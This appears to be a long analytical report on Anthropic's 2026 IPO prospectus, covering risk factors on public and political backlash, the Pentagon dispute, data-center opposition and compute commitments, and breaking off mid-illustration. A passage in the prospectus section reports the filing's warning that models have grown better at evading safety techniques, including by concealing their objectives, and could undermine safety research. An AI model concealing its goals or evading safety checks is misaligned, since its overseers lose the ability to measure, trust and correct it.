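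The last question concerned revenue as well as reputation. 杨 explains that Anthropic was urging its infrastructure partners to build as fast as they could because an AI company's sales depend directly on its computing capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue had just passed $65 billion, and a construction slowdown could weaken that growth. The retellings omit Rao's answer. Wealth Professional, citing The New York Times, reports that, on margins, the executives said their models would keep improving, so the company could keep charging a premium.

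Other outlets repeated the claim about the prospectus with differing certainty and scope. CNBC's headline said the filing "will" show the backlash as a risk factor, and 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO招股书将把AI反弹情绪列为风险因素* (2026) was equally definite. 杨 wrote that the backlash was expected to be a key risk factor, under a headline that said only that it might be listed. Wealth Professional mentioned opposition to data center construction but not hostility to AI. Anthropic could satisfy the narrowest version by discussing only building permits, whereas the broader one would require it to tell investors that many people dislike its product.

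"Key risk factor" was CNBC's phrase and has no legal meaning, since Item 105 does not rank material risks. The sources may have meant that the risk would appear in the summary at the front, that it would be discussed at length, or that they considered it important.

Nobody outside the process could settle this in August. The retellings quote nothing from the draft and do not say whether CNBC's sources had read it or only heard about it. The SEC was also still reviewing the draft, so the wording could change. Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from the technology site Gizmodo, and Wealth Professional says that the company declined to comment but does not say to whom. This silence is weak evidence either way, because US securities law restricts what a company may say about its shares while it is preparing to sell them.

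Other August reports about the IPO, also from unnamed sources, were more accurate about its size than its dates. The Journal's sources expected the IPO in September or early October. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026) said the public filing could come by the end of August. It came on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The same article correctly forecast that the sale would match or beat SpaceX's record. Anthropic's offering came to about $93.5 billion, against $86.2 billion for SpaceX by Bloomberg's count, though it fell short of the $100 billion that Wealth Professional thought possible. CNBC's central claim was more credible than the forecasts about timing, because a well-placed person could know what was in an existing draft, whereas dates can slip for reasons that no source controls. The final wording was still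 uncertain.

### Gizmodo's version and the comparison with SpaceX

Many readers learned of the story from Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, published on 22 August. Gizmodo went further than CNBC by using "upfront" in the headline, which implies candor, and by writing below it that the prospectus will "dwell" on the topic, which implies a long discussion. But a company can list a key risk factor in one paragraph written by its lawyers. Gizmodo also added its own speculation that, "depending how deep the prospectus goes", it might have to acknowledge disruptive protests, including reported gunshots and at least one Molotov cocktail.

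Gizmodo considered the disclosure remarkable and, in support, compared it with the prospectus of the rocket company SpaceX, which had gone public earlier in the year and had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's prospectus listed backlash against xAI's chatbot Grok as a risk, but Gizmodo wrote that "philosophical opposition to AI itself doesn't appear to be in there".

The Grok warning concerns particular features, including a "Spicy" mode that generates sexual images and videos and an "Unhinged" voice mode with a combative personality, according to a separate Gizmodo article. The passage, which users quoted at length in a Hacker News thread started by newsomix9xl, says these modes could lead to exploitative images made without consent, and then to "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash", lawsuits or limits on where the company can sell its products.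 SpaceX could reduce this risk by switching the modes off. Anthropic can't do the same if people object to AI itself, because AI is all it sells.

Another passage posted in the thread is closer to Anthropic's situation, though it is not about AI. SpaceX warned that the actions and statements of Musk and his companies attract an immense amount of media attention, which could help or harm its relations with customers and regulators. Like Anthropic, SpaceX was telling investors that its leader's public statements may cost it money.

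SpaceX had good reason to worry about data centers. Its AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to its amended filing of 3 June, the *S-1/A*. At the end of March, the business's computing equipment could draw one gigawatt of power, up from 0.3 a year earlier, and SpaceX planned to spend part of its IPO proceeds on more equipment.

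SpaceX's filing apparently did mention one local dispute. An unsigned article on the website ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle says that the filing lists as a risk a lawsuit by environmental groups over the gas turbines that power AI data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, and that the suit put required permits in doubt. The source is weak, but its account fits Gizmodo's observation that the prospectus discusses natural gas under regulation and not as a matter of public anger. SpaceX seems to have treated opposition as a legal problem at particular sites, so a search for words such as "backlash" would miss that kind of disclosure.

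Timing also explains part of the difference. SpaceX filed its amendment six weeks before New York paused permits for the largest data centers and two months before Texas stopped approving them. A lawyer drafting risk factors in May had much less to describe than one revising them in August. The contrast Gizmodo drew may therefore reflect that summer's events as much as any difference in honesty between the companies.

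### Health care as an answer to public hostility

Other companies were also investing in medicine. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Nvidia and the drug maker Eli Lilly were building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory in San Francisco, and that Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug discovery spinoff, had recently raised $2.1 billion. The article gives no comparable sum for Anthropic. It quotes Amodei as hoping for "incredible results in the coming years and some early glimmers in the coming months".

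The choice of medicine makes sense because medical research was the one bright spot for AI in the Annenberg survey. Health care would also bring in revenue, so investors could support the plan even if they doubted its effect on public opinion. Lloyd Price, a partner at Nelson Advisors, which advises on digital health mergers, told Bettelheim the plan was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". He thought real medical advances could make people see AI as an essential public utility instead of a threat to the environment and security.

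It is less clear that this would get data centers built. A town that refuses a data center gives up the tax revenue and construction jobs, but its residents can still take any drug that AI helps to discover, because the computing can happen somewhere else. A cure therefore gives them little reason to accept the noise and power lines in their own town. The Annenberg survey is consistent with this, since its heavy users of AI liked the technology but not a data center nearby. The University of Virginia experiment is more encouraging for the plan, because it linked reactions to data centers to the reputation of the whole industry, so a better reputation might soften local opposition.

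The plan was also slow compared with the events it was supposed to influence. Bettelheim notes that breakthroughs may be years away, but the midterm elections and the share sale were both due within months. Even a successful drug might do little for the reputation of AI companies, because it is hard to say how much the software contributed. Price said people often asked where the breakthrough was that had led directly to a new drug, and called drug discovery "a team sport" in which AI is only one player.

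Medicine could also give people new reasons to be hostile to AI. AI is already speeding up drug development and helping doctors read scans, but it has also made care more expensive, partly because software that documents treatment more thoroughly leads to higher bills. Many Americans blame drug companies' profits for high prices, and Bettelheim warns that an AI company could face the same anger if it seems to put profits ahead of patients. A model that is good at biology might also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic put strict safeguards on Fable 5 after concluding that the model could give "significant uplift" to a person with bad intentions.

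Outsiders therefore know only the plan's general direction and what Anthropic hopes it will achieve. The accounts of the investor meetings contain no budget, no named disease or product, and no target for public opinion, so investors had nothing specific to hold the company to. Amodei set a demanding test, which was to cure diseases rather than promise to, and he said in August 2026 that AI companies had not yet met it.

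## What the published prospectus says about public and political hostility

In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that officials might punish it for its views on AI safety. It also said AI could displace workers, concentrate wealth and endanger humanity, all of which are reasons for the public to dislike the technology. In August, CNBC had predicted that the prospectus would warn about ordinary people's hostility to AI and data centers. The passages quoted in the press are mostly about politicians and catastrophes, and there is only indirect evidence that the filing contains the warning CNBC predicted.

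### Retaliation by officials

Anthropic wrote that its public positions, values, advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It also wrote that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc took the first quotation from Politico's coverage and the second from Axios.

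Anthropic stated the criticism as fact in the first sentence but presented official consequences only as a possibility in the second, although a federal court had ruled in August that the government had already retaliated against the company. Someone who read only the second sentence might think that no agency had acted yet, but the filing corrects that impression by also listing Anthropic's open disputes with the federal government.

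The prospectus names neither President Trump nor his administration. In September Trump had attacked Amodei on Truth Social, his social network, calling him a "perfect little angel". The phrase "influential political figures" covers Trump without limiting the warning to one person, so it would still apply under another president. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid provoking him. The omission matters little to investors, since the disputes make it obvious whose hostility the company means.

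Anthropic wrote that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, treat it worse in government contracts, and treat its staff worse in visa decisions.

An investigation can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, even if officials never bring a case. The investigation takes up executives' and lawyers' time, forces the company to hand over documents, and can worry customers for as long as it stays open.

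Anthropic wrote that it could face enforcement that companies in a similar position might not. Whether rivals face the same enforcement matters more than how strict the rule is, because a rule that binds every AI company raises costs for all of them, while one enforced only against Anthropic gives its customers a reason to switch to a competitor. Selective enforcement is also hard to prove, since no agency can pursue every violation and most can give a lawful reason for choosing a particular target.

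The warning about contracts describes something that had largely happened. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump said in February he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The remaining danger is that the ban lasts or spreads to companies that sell to the government and would rather not depend on a supplier that officials dislike.

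Visas are a less obvious way for the US government to put pressure on Anthropic. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, and most foreign employees need the government's permission to work in the US. If decisions were slow or unfavorable, Anthropic could lose people it would struggle to replace. Officials could apply this pressure case by case, without announcing a measure against the company.

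None of these actions requires the public to dislike AI, since a president can act against a company whether or not it is popular. Most Americans think the government has regulated AI too little, so Anthropic could please many voters by campaigning for regulation while angering officials who oppose it. If Anthropic kept quiet to placate those officials, it might lose some of the public's trust.

Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Shareholders who think this advocacy is bad for business cannot outvote the founders. The directors of a public benefit corporation can also defend advocacy that reduces profit as part of the public benefit they must balance against profit, an argument that an ordinary board lacks.

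### The Pentagon and other federal disputes

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how such retaliation can work. The government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers considered a danger to national security.

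Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern parallel designations under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

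That argument seems to apply to any AI company that can change a model after selling access to it. If officials use it only against Anthropic, the case is also an example of the unequal treatment described in the risk factors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November, so one designation was still in force when people bought shares in the IPO, although another had been ruled unconstitutional.

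In the filing, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A manufacturer that also supplies the military might hesitate to build Claude into its software while the designation is in force. A bank with no military business might still want the right to cancel if the government took further steps. These customers need not object to AI. A court victory years later would not bring back the sales lost in the meantime.

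The same dispute could help the company's reputation. People who fear government surveillance may think better of a company that refused to take part in it, and some may choose Claude for that reason. A risk section does not have to mention such benefits, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose only risks.

Stanciuc lists several other federal matters in the filing. The Commerce Department could bring back export controls, which could cut Anthropic off from foreign customers. The Federal Trade Commission has an open inquiry. The White House has a framework that applies to AI models before release, which could affect when new ones come out. Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny.

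These matters are weaker evidence of retaliation than the Pentagon dispute, where a court has found retaliation. Competition authorities might well examine deals between an AI developer and some of the world's largest technology companies even if the developer's chief executive had never criticized anyone. The list therefore shows how many ways the government could hurt Anthropic, but not how much of the danger would disappear if the company stopped its advocacy.

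Nolan also includes possible nationalization among the political risks, though hostility might not be the motive. Even a government on good terms with Anthropic's management might want control of the company because it considers the technology too valuable or too dangerous to leave in private hands.

### Harms that could turn people against AI

Anthropic's prospectus also describes harms that AI could do to people who aren't shareholders. According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, the filing discusses job losses, concentrated power, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to the company. Public hostility is one way harm to others could become such a cost. If Claude replaces a customer's accountants, Anthropic loses nothing directly and may earn more. But it starts to lose money when enough displaced workers, and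 people who fear they will be next, support taxes or restrictions on AI.

Anthropic comes close to describing this process in a passage on inequality that Nolan quotes. The company wrote that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and among countries, and that this could "erode trust, harm society" and upset relations between states. This resembles Amodei's argument in August that AI's unpopularity is a crisis of trust. However, Anthropic does not say in the quoted sentence that people who lose trust will boycott Claude or vote against data centers.

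Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks the filing neglects some harms to workers. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills when people let software do the work. Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail when a business pushes for higher productivity. Chakravorti proposes that the company publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

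The proposal builds on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct materially affects, and Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results. A statement that included results might address public distrust better than risk factors, which lawyers write for investors. But several of the harms Chakravorti wants covered come from other organizations' systems, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. Anthropic can reasonably say it did not cause those harms, though they may still hurt the company if the public judges the AI industry as a whole, as the University of Virginia experiment suggests people do with data centers.

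In its most quoted warnings, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models could also develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

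Some of these dangers arise inside Anthropic. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

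An accident or attack involving AI could change public opinion faster than an advertising campaign. Anthropic noted that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. The company also warned that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Victims might then not be fully compensated, or taxpayers might have to pay. Either outcome would give people a stronger grievance against AI companies than noise or electricity bills do.

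Opinions differ on how frank these passages are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls them the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". Mowshowitz thought the company was playing the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. The two judgments use different standards, since the warnings are extreme for a share sale but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. People who see the warnings in the news are more likely to compare them with those of other companies, and may take them as an admission that the product is dangerous.

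A serious incident would probably damage Anthropic's reputation more than that of a rival that had promised less. On the cover page of the prospectus, the company links its legal structure to its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, and it presented the IPO as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. Customers who chose Claude because they thought its maker was careful would have less reason to stay after an incident. The company's image also depends heavily on Amodei, whose reputation Nolan counts among the risks that stood out in the filing.

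Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone suing over harm from a model could cite an old blog post or interview to argue that Anthropic had foreseen the danger and released the model anyway. Anthropic has reason to describe the risks fully in the prospectus, because investors can sue over omissions, but each detailed warning may also help people who later sue over harm.

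### Public dislike of AI and opposition to data centers

Evidence that Anthropic also warned about ordinary people's dislike of AI is weaker. The best comes from Mowshowitz's close reading of the S-1, published two days after the S-1 appeared. Its section headed "Why They Hate Us" falls between one on competing AI laboratories and others on catastrophe, misaligned models, lawsuits and regulation. Risk factors typically cover these subjects, so the heading probably refers to a passage about hostility to Anthropic or its industry.

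"They" could still mean politicians or customers. It more likely means the public than politicians, because Mowshowitz has another heading, "We're Too Safety", that seems to fit the warnings about the company's stance on safety. But the heading is a commentator's joke, not the filing's own language, so it cannot show whether Anthropic described particular events, such as the votes in Missouri, or wrote only that negative perceptions of AI could harm its business. Under Item 105, that difference matters more than whether the filing mentions the subject at all.

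The closest evidence on data centers is a Heatmap News headline, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026), which also mentions California wildfires. Anthropic evidently told investors that it might not get enough electricity for its computing. This risk overlaps with local opposition but is distinct from it. A data center in a town that wants it can still lack power because the utility has no spare capacity or a transformer arrives late, while residents elsewhere may persuade a council to refuse a permit for a site with plenty of power.

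The cause of a delay affects what investors should expect next. A transformer shortage may ease with time and money as manufacturers make more transformers. But local opposition can grow as companies build more, and a company that generates its own power to avoid burdening the grid may give its neighbors a new complaint about noise or pollution. An investor who read about scarce electricity but not about opposition could therefore expect the problem to fade when it was growing.

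A warning about power could also describe the effects of opposition without naming it as the cause. A lawyer could present the Texas audit and New York's pause on permits as changes in energy or environmental regulation, much as SpaceX seems to have treated the dispute over its gas turbines as a legal matter. Investors would then learn that approvals might take longer without being told that angry voters were part of the reason.

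The "ESG backlash" in the headline is also narrower than public hostility. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, standards some investors use to judge companies on more than profit. A fund that follows them might refuse to hold Anthropic's shares because of the electricity its models use. Some American politicians object to the standards themselves and may penalize companies that adopt them. Companies can face both kinds of pressure, but neither is evidence that residents oppose a nearby data center or that consumers distrust AI.

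### Amendments before the sale

The quotations come from the version of 26 October, which Anthropic could still change before the sale. It filed at least three amendments, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, one day before the registration took effect. A sentence quoted from the October version matters in a lawsuit only if it was still in the prospectus when the registration took effect.

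The risk factors begin on page 26 of the original and page 30 of the amendment, so Anthropic added about four pages before them. The new pages could contain financial information, since the company had reported a new quarter, or a longer summary of the risks, which also belongs near the front. The change in page number does not show whether Anthropic edited the risk section, including its passages on political figures.

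Anthropic had reason to review those passages, because the midterm elections took place on 3 November, after the first public version. The company kept the cover's description of its legal form and commitment to safety almost word for word. This suggests it did not change how it presented itself to the public during the road show, but it is poor evidence about whether the risk factors changed.

### The August report compared with the filing

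CNBC's central claim is still unconfirmed, but none of the passages quoted from the filing contradict it. The table also includes related claims from the Wall Street Journal and Gizmodo.

| Claim in August 2026 | Evidence from the filing and its coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prospectus will list hostility to AI as a risk (CNBC) | Mowshowitz has a part headed "Why They Hate Us"; quoted passages concern officials and harms from AI | Likely, but not confirmed |
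| It will also list hostility to data centers (CNBC) | Heatmap News mentions data center power and ESG backlash | Not confirmed |
| The backlash will be a "key" risk (CNBC) | The word has no legal meaning, and no quoted passage shows where or how fully the subject appears | Not checkable |
| Investors asked Krishna Rao about a slowdown in construction (CNBC) | The meetings were private | Not checkable in a prospectus |
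| Annualized revenue had passed $65 billion (earlier reports) | Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz and $17.0 billion according to Anthropic's IPO website, or at least $67 billion a year | Consistent |
| Tension with the Trump administration was a concern for investors (Wall Street Journal) | Anthropic warned of retaliation and listed federal disputes | Supported |
| The filing might have to acknowledge protests and gunshots (Gizmodo) | No quoted passage mentions them | Not confirmed |

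The first claim is likely to be true. Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and covered subjects ranging from human extinction to wildfires. It would be strange for its lawyers to include those and leave out the unpopularity of AI, which pollsters had measured and investors had asked about. The same reasoning applies less strongly to data centers, because the lawyers could have covered the practical consequences under electricity and permits. The SEC publishes the full text, so anyone can check the exact wording of both passages.

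The word "key" is harder to check against the prospectus. As an example of a risk factor, 杨 cited SpaceX's warning that poor economic and political conditions around the world could hurt its business. A similarly general sentence about public opinion would make CNBC's report technically correct but give investors almost no information. "Key" would be a fair description if Anthropic instead put the backlash in the summary at the front, or explained how a state moratorium could reduce its computing capacity.

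Gizmodo made the strongest claim, and the available quotations support it least. It expected the prospectus, the most important formal document for investors, to acknowledge a public outcry, and noted that politicians of both parties were increasingly campaigning against AI. The politicians in the quoted risk factors are influential figures who criticize Anthropic for its own positions and advocacy, whereas the candidates Gizmodo described were responding to voters who want limits on AI.

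The phrase "political backlash" is poor evidence for CNBC's report because Anthropic used it to describe how officials might respond to the company's views on regulation and safety. Many of the Americans polled have nearly the opposite complaint, that governments have let AI companies do too much.

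## How public opposition could cost Anthropic money

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing capacity from other companies, so it may have too little for its customers if opponents of AI block data centers. If public opposition instead turns customers against AI, Anthropic may have to pay for capacity that nobody uses.

Anthropic seems to have warned investors that data centers could be blocked. *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) relies on an account of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. According to that account, the risk factors include growing organized opposition to data center construction, which could target projects linked to Anthropic. This evidence is secondhand, but it is the best so far that CNBC was right about data centers in August. Anthropic also warned that delays in securing energy, water and other services for its dedicated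 data centers could slow the arrival of new capacity.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November. Revenue for July through September 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But the company went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of short-term computing capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

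Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

The payments ahead are much larger. In the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $69.8 billion falls due, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Some of the long-term contracts set minimum purchases or are "take-or-pay", so Anthropic may have to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

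SpaceX is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power. *Anthropic*, a June analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), put the payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or at most $45 billion over three years. By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Under the June terms, either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

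Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, even among articles in the same magazine. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, both wrote for Fortune within a day of Forlini, but they counted different groups of contracts.

| Total | Source | What it counts | Version of the prospectus |
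|---|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Forlini | Contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and last 1 to 20 years | 26 October |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | 26 October |
| About $450 billion | Tiarsmith | Cloud agreements, most of them non-cancellable | 26 October |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future cloud purchases from the main partners | 26 October |
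| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and leases of chips | 26 October |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, 70% of it non-cancellable | 26 October |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough total for compute | 26 October |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase agreements and leases, including those signed after 30 September and leases that have not started | 2 November |

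The October totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The November figure is the most complete, and almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of it is for the period through 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Nearly all the rest is for 2031 through 2045.

Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic or its partners can end, or that start only once certain conditions are met. The remaining $682 billion or so is not subject to such terms. On top of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that have no fixed dollar amount, as suppliers deliver the capacity.

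### Refused and delayed permits

A refused permit first costs the developer, which may already have paid for land, engineers and lawyers. The cloud supplier that planned to use the building then has less capacity to sell, and Anthropic has less to rent. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview that predates the prospectus, Rolfes said that Anthropic would then have to limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly costlier capacity elsewhere. Late projects would therefore hurt its growth and margins.

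Rolfes also pointed out that a contract for capacity is not the same as a data center with permits and power. He wanted the prospectus to show how much of the 2027 and 2028 capacity was under construction, when it would have electricity, and the financial effect of any delay, none of which can be determined from the commitment totals.

Residents have already helped delay a decision on one project meant for Anthropic, in the Australian state of Queensland. The Western Downs Digital Park, about 250 kilometers west of Brisbane, would be Anthropic's first site in Australia, with the company as its main tenant. Its planned computing load is 1.44 gigawatts, more than four times the roughly 300 megawatts in the SpaceX deal that Rolfes described. The local council received nearly 600 submissions, all either opposing the project or asking for a delay until the developer had dealt with environmental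 problems, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic首个澳洲数据中心遇阻* (2026). In late November the state told the council to delay its decision for 60 working days while the state finished a framework for weighing the effects on electricity, water and the community. That pushes the decision on the A$32 billion project into 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026).

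The developer, Zerra DC of Singapore, will probably bear the cost of this delay first, because it has to keep the project going without knowing whether it can build. Anthropic has not lost any current sales, because the site does not exist yet, and a construction schedule that takes years may absorb a pause of about three months. Anthropic and the project said in a joint statement that they were confident of resolving the state's demands. The harm would become serious if the state rejected the project or approved it only at a much smaller size.

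Local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed about 45 data center projects worth $68 billion between April and June 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That is about half the value of the previous quarter, although polls showed opposition rising in those months. A shift in tactics may partly explain the drop: communities had begun to seek bans before developers could apply for permits, as 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026) reported. Early bans could reduce the land available for data centers while lowering the tally, because projects that are never proposed can't be counted as blocked. Neither report says how many of the 45 projects would have served Anthropic.

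A program called Anthropic Direct could increase Anthropic's exposure to construction delays. Partners find the land, secure the power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases or buys much of the equipment inside. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data center. In an ordinary cloud deal, the supplier pays for this equipment and loses money if it sits in a warehouse because the building is late. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic could bear some of that loss, depending on when each lease begins.

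Interest on Anthropic's financing would add to the cost of waiting. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, the chip company, has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent through notes. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, a year's interest would come to about $3.8 billion, whether or not the chips were working.

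A late building would also mean that Anthropic pays for short-term capacity for longer. The company told investors that Anthropic Direct would let it replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

### Costlier sites and electricity

Opponents can also raise the price of a data center without stopping it. Officials may require a developer to generate its own electricity, pay for new power lines or give up a tax break, as Pennsylvania's governor did in August. The developer or cloud supplier pays these costs first. If its contract with Anthropic has a fixed price, it must absorb them until the contract ends, but it can ask for a higher price in the next one.

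If all of Anthropic's suppliers charged 1% more, the company's payments due in the year after September 2026 would rise by about $700 million, which is more than its third-quarter operating loss.

Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, a drop worth about $0.7 billion at that quarter's revenue. This gives only a rough idea of the premium for short-term capacity, because other costs and prices changed too. It is also poor evidence about the effect of the backlash, because Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in three months and the company may simply have needed more capacity than it had reserved.

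A lasting increase in the price of computing capacity would matter more to shareholders than one bad quarter. In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Rolfes thought the company would have to keep 40 to 50 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for compute to justify that price. He estimated that it would be worth at most $290 billion if it kept less than 35 cents. That scenario also assumes much slower sales, so compute costs alone would not cause the whole drop.

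### New laws on AI

Anthropic would be the first to pay for laws that regulate AI models. It would need staff, tests and paperwork to comply, but these are probably minor expenses next to compute for a company that earns $17 billion in a quarter. A law that delayed or restricted its products could cost far more. Anthropic credits its growth to new models and products that increased usage, and its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a law delayed a major model by three months, part of such an increase might also come three months late.

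Analysts disagree on how serious this is. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) says the company is right to worry about its regulatory future. Rolfes told Morningstar that regulation is not a hurdle in itself, because it only sets standards that companies have to meet in each country. But he also thought that a failure by an AI agent with access to real systems could bring lawsuits, tighter rules, higher security costs and slower launches. His view that regulation is not a hurdle in itself is more convincing for rules that every AI company can meet at similar cost than for a law passed in anger after an accident.

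State laws prompted by public hostility have so far shown little sign of costing Anthropic sales. About 30 state legislatures had proposed or passed rules by September, but these concerned the location of data centers and their use of power and water. Such rules raise the cost of computing capacity but don't restrict what Claude may do.

It would also be hard to separate the effects of a new law from those of Anthropic's own safety policy. In the November amendment, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules slowed a launch, investors would see the same loss of revenue as if a law had slowed it.

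### Customers and recruits who stay away

If customers turned away from Claude, Anthropic would bear the loss first and perhaps alone, because its suppliers could still demand the minimum payments. Many customers, by contrast, can reduce their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, Kahn reported. About 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that charge by use.

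Anthropic has tried to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That would cover less than two months of the payments Anthropic owes in the year after September.

A drop in sales could also make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for the company to revenue targets, according to Rijo's article on the exhibits. A boycott or a capacity shortage could therefore reduce Anthropic's funding just when it needed cash to meet its commitments.

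The sales figures show no sign of a boycott. The number of customers that each brought in more than $100,000 in twelve months rose from 950 in September 2025 to over 11,900 a year later. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to customers' dislike of some recent Claude models, concerns about how Fable retains data, and strong competition from OpenAI. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million. Some customers may have left because they disapprove of AI, but others have more than replaced any who did.

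People who dislike AI companies could also refuse to work for Anthropic or ask for more money. The extra pay would probably be small compared with the cost of compute. In June, Rolfes estimated that share-based pay for about 5,000 employees could be $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter. Raising it by a tenth would add $50 million to $150 million a quarter. Losing a few researchers essential to the next model could cost more, but no one has published evidence that the backlash is causing such departures.

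### An illustration: a tenth of capacity arrives six months late

The following example shows how a delay would affect Anthropic's accounts. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic plans to use $70 billion of capacity over a year, spread evenly. This is roughly the amount due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.
- A tenth of this capacity arrives six months late, so the company goes without $3.5 billion of it.
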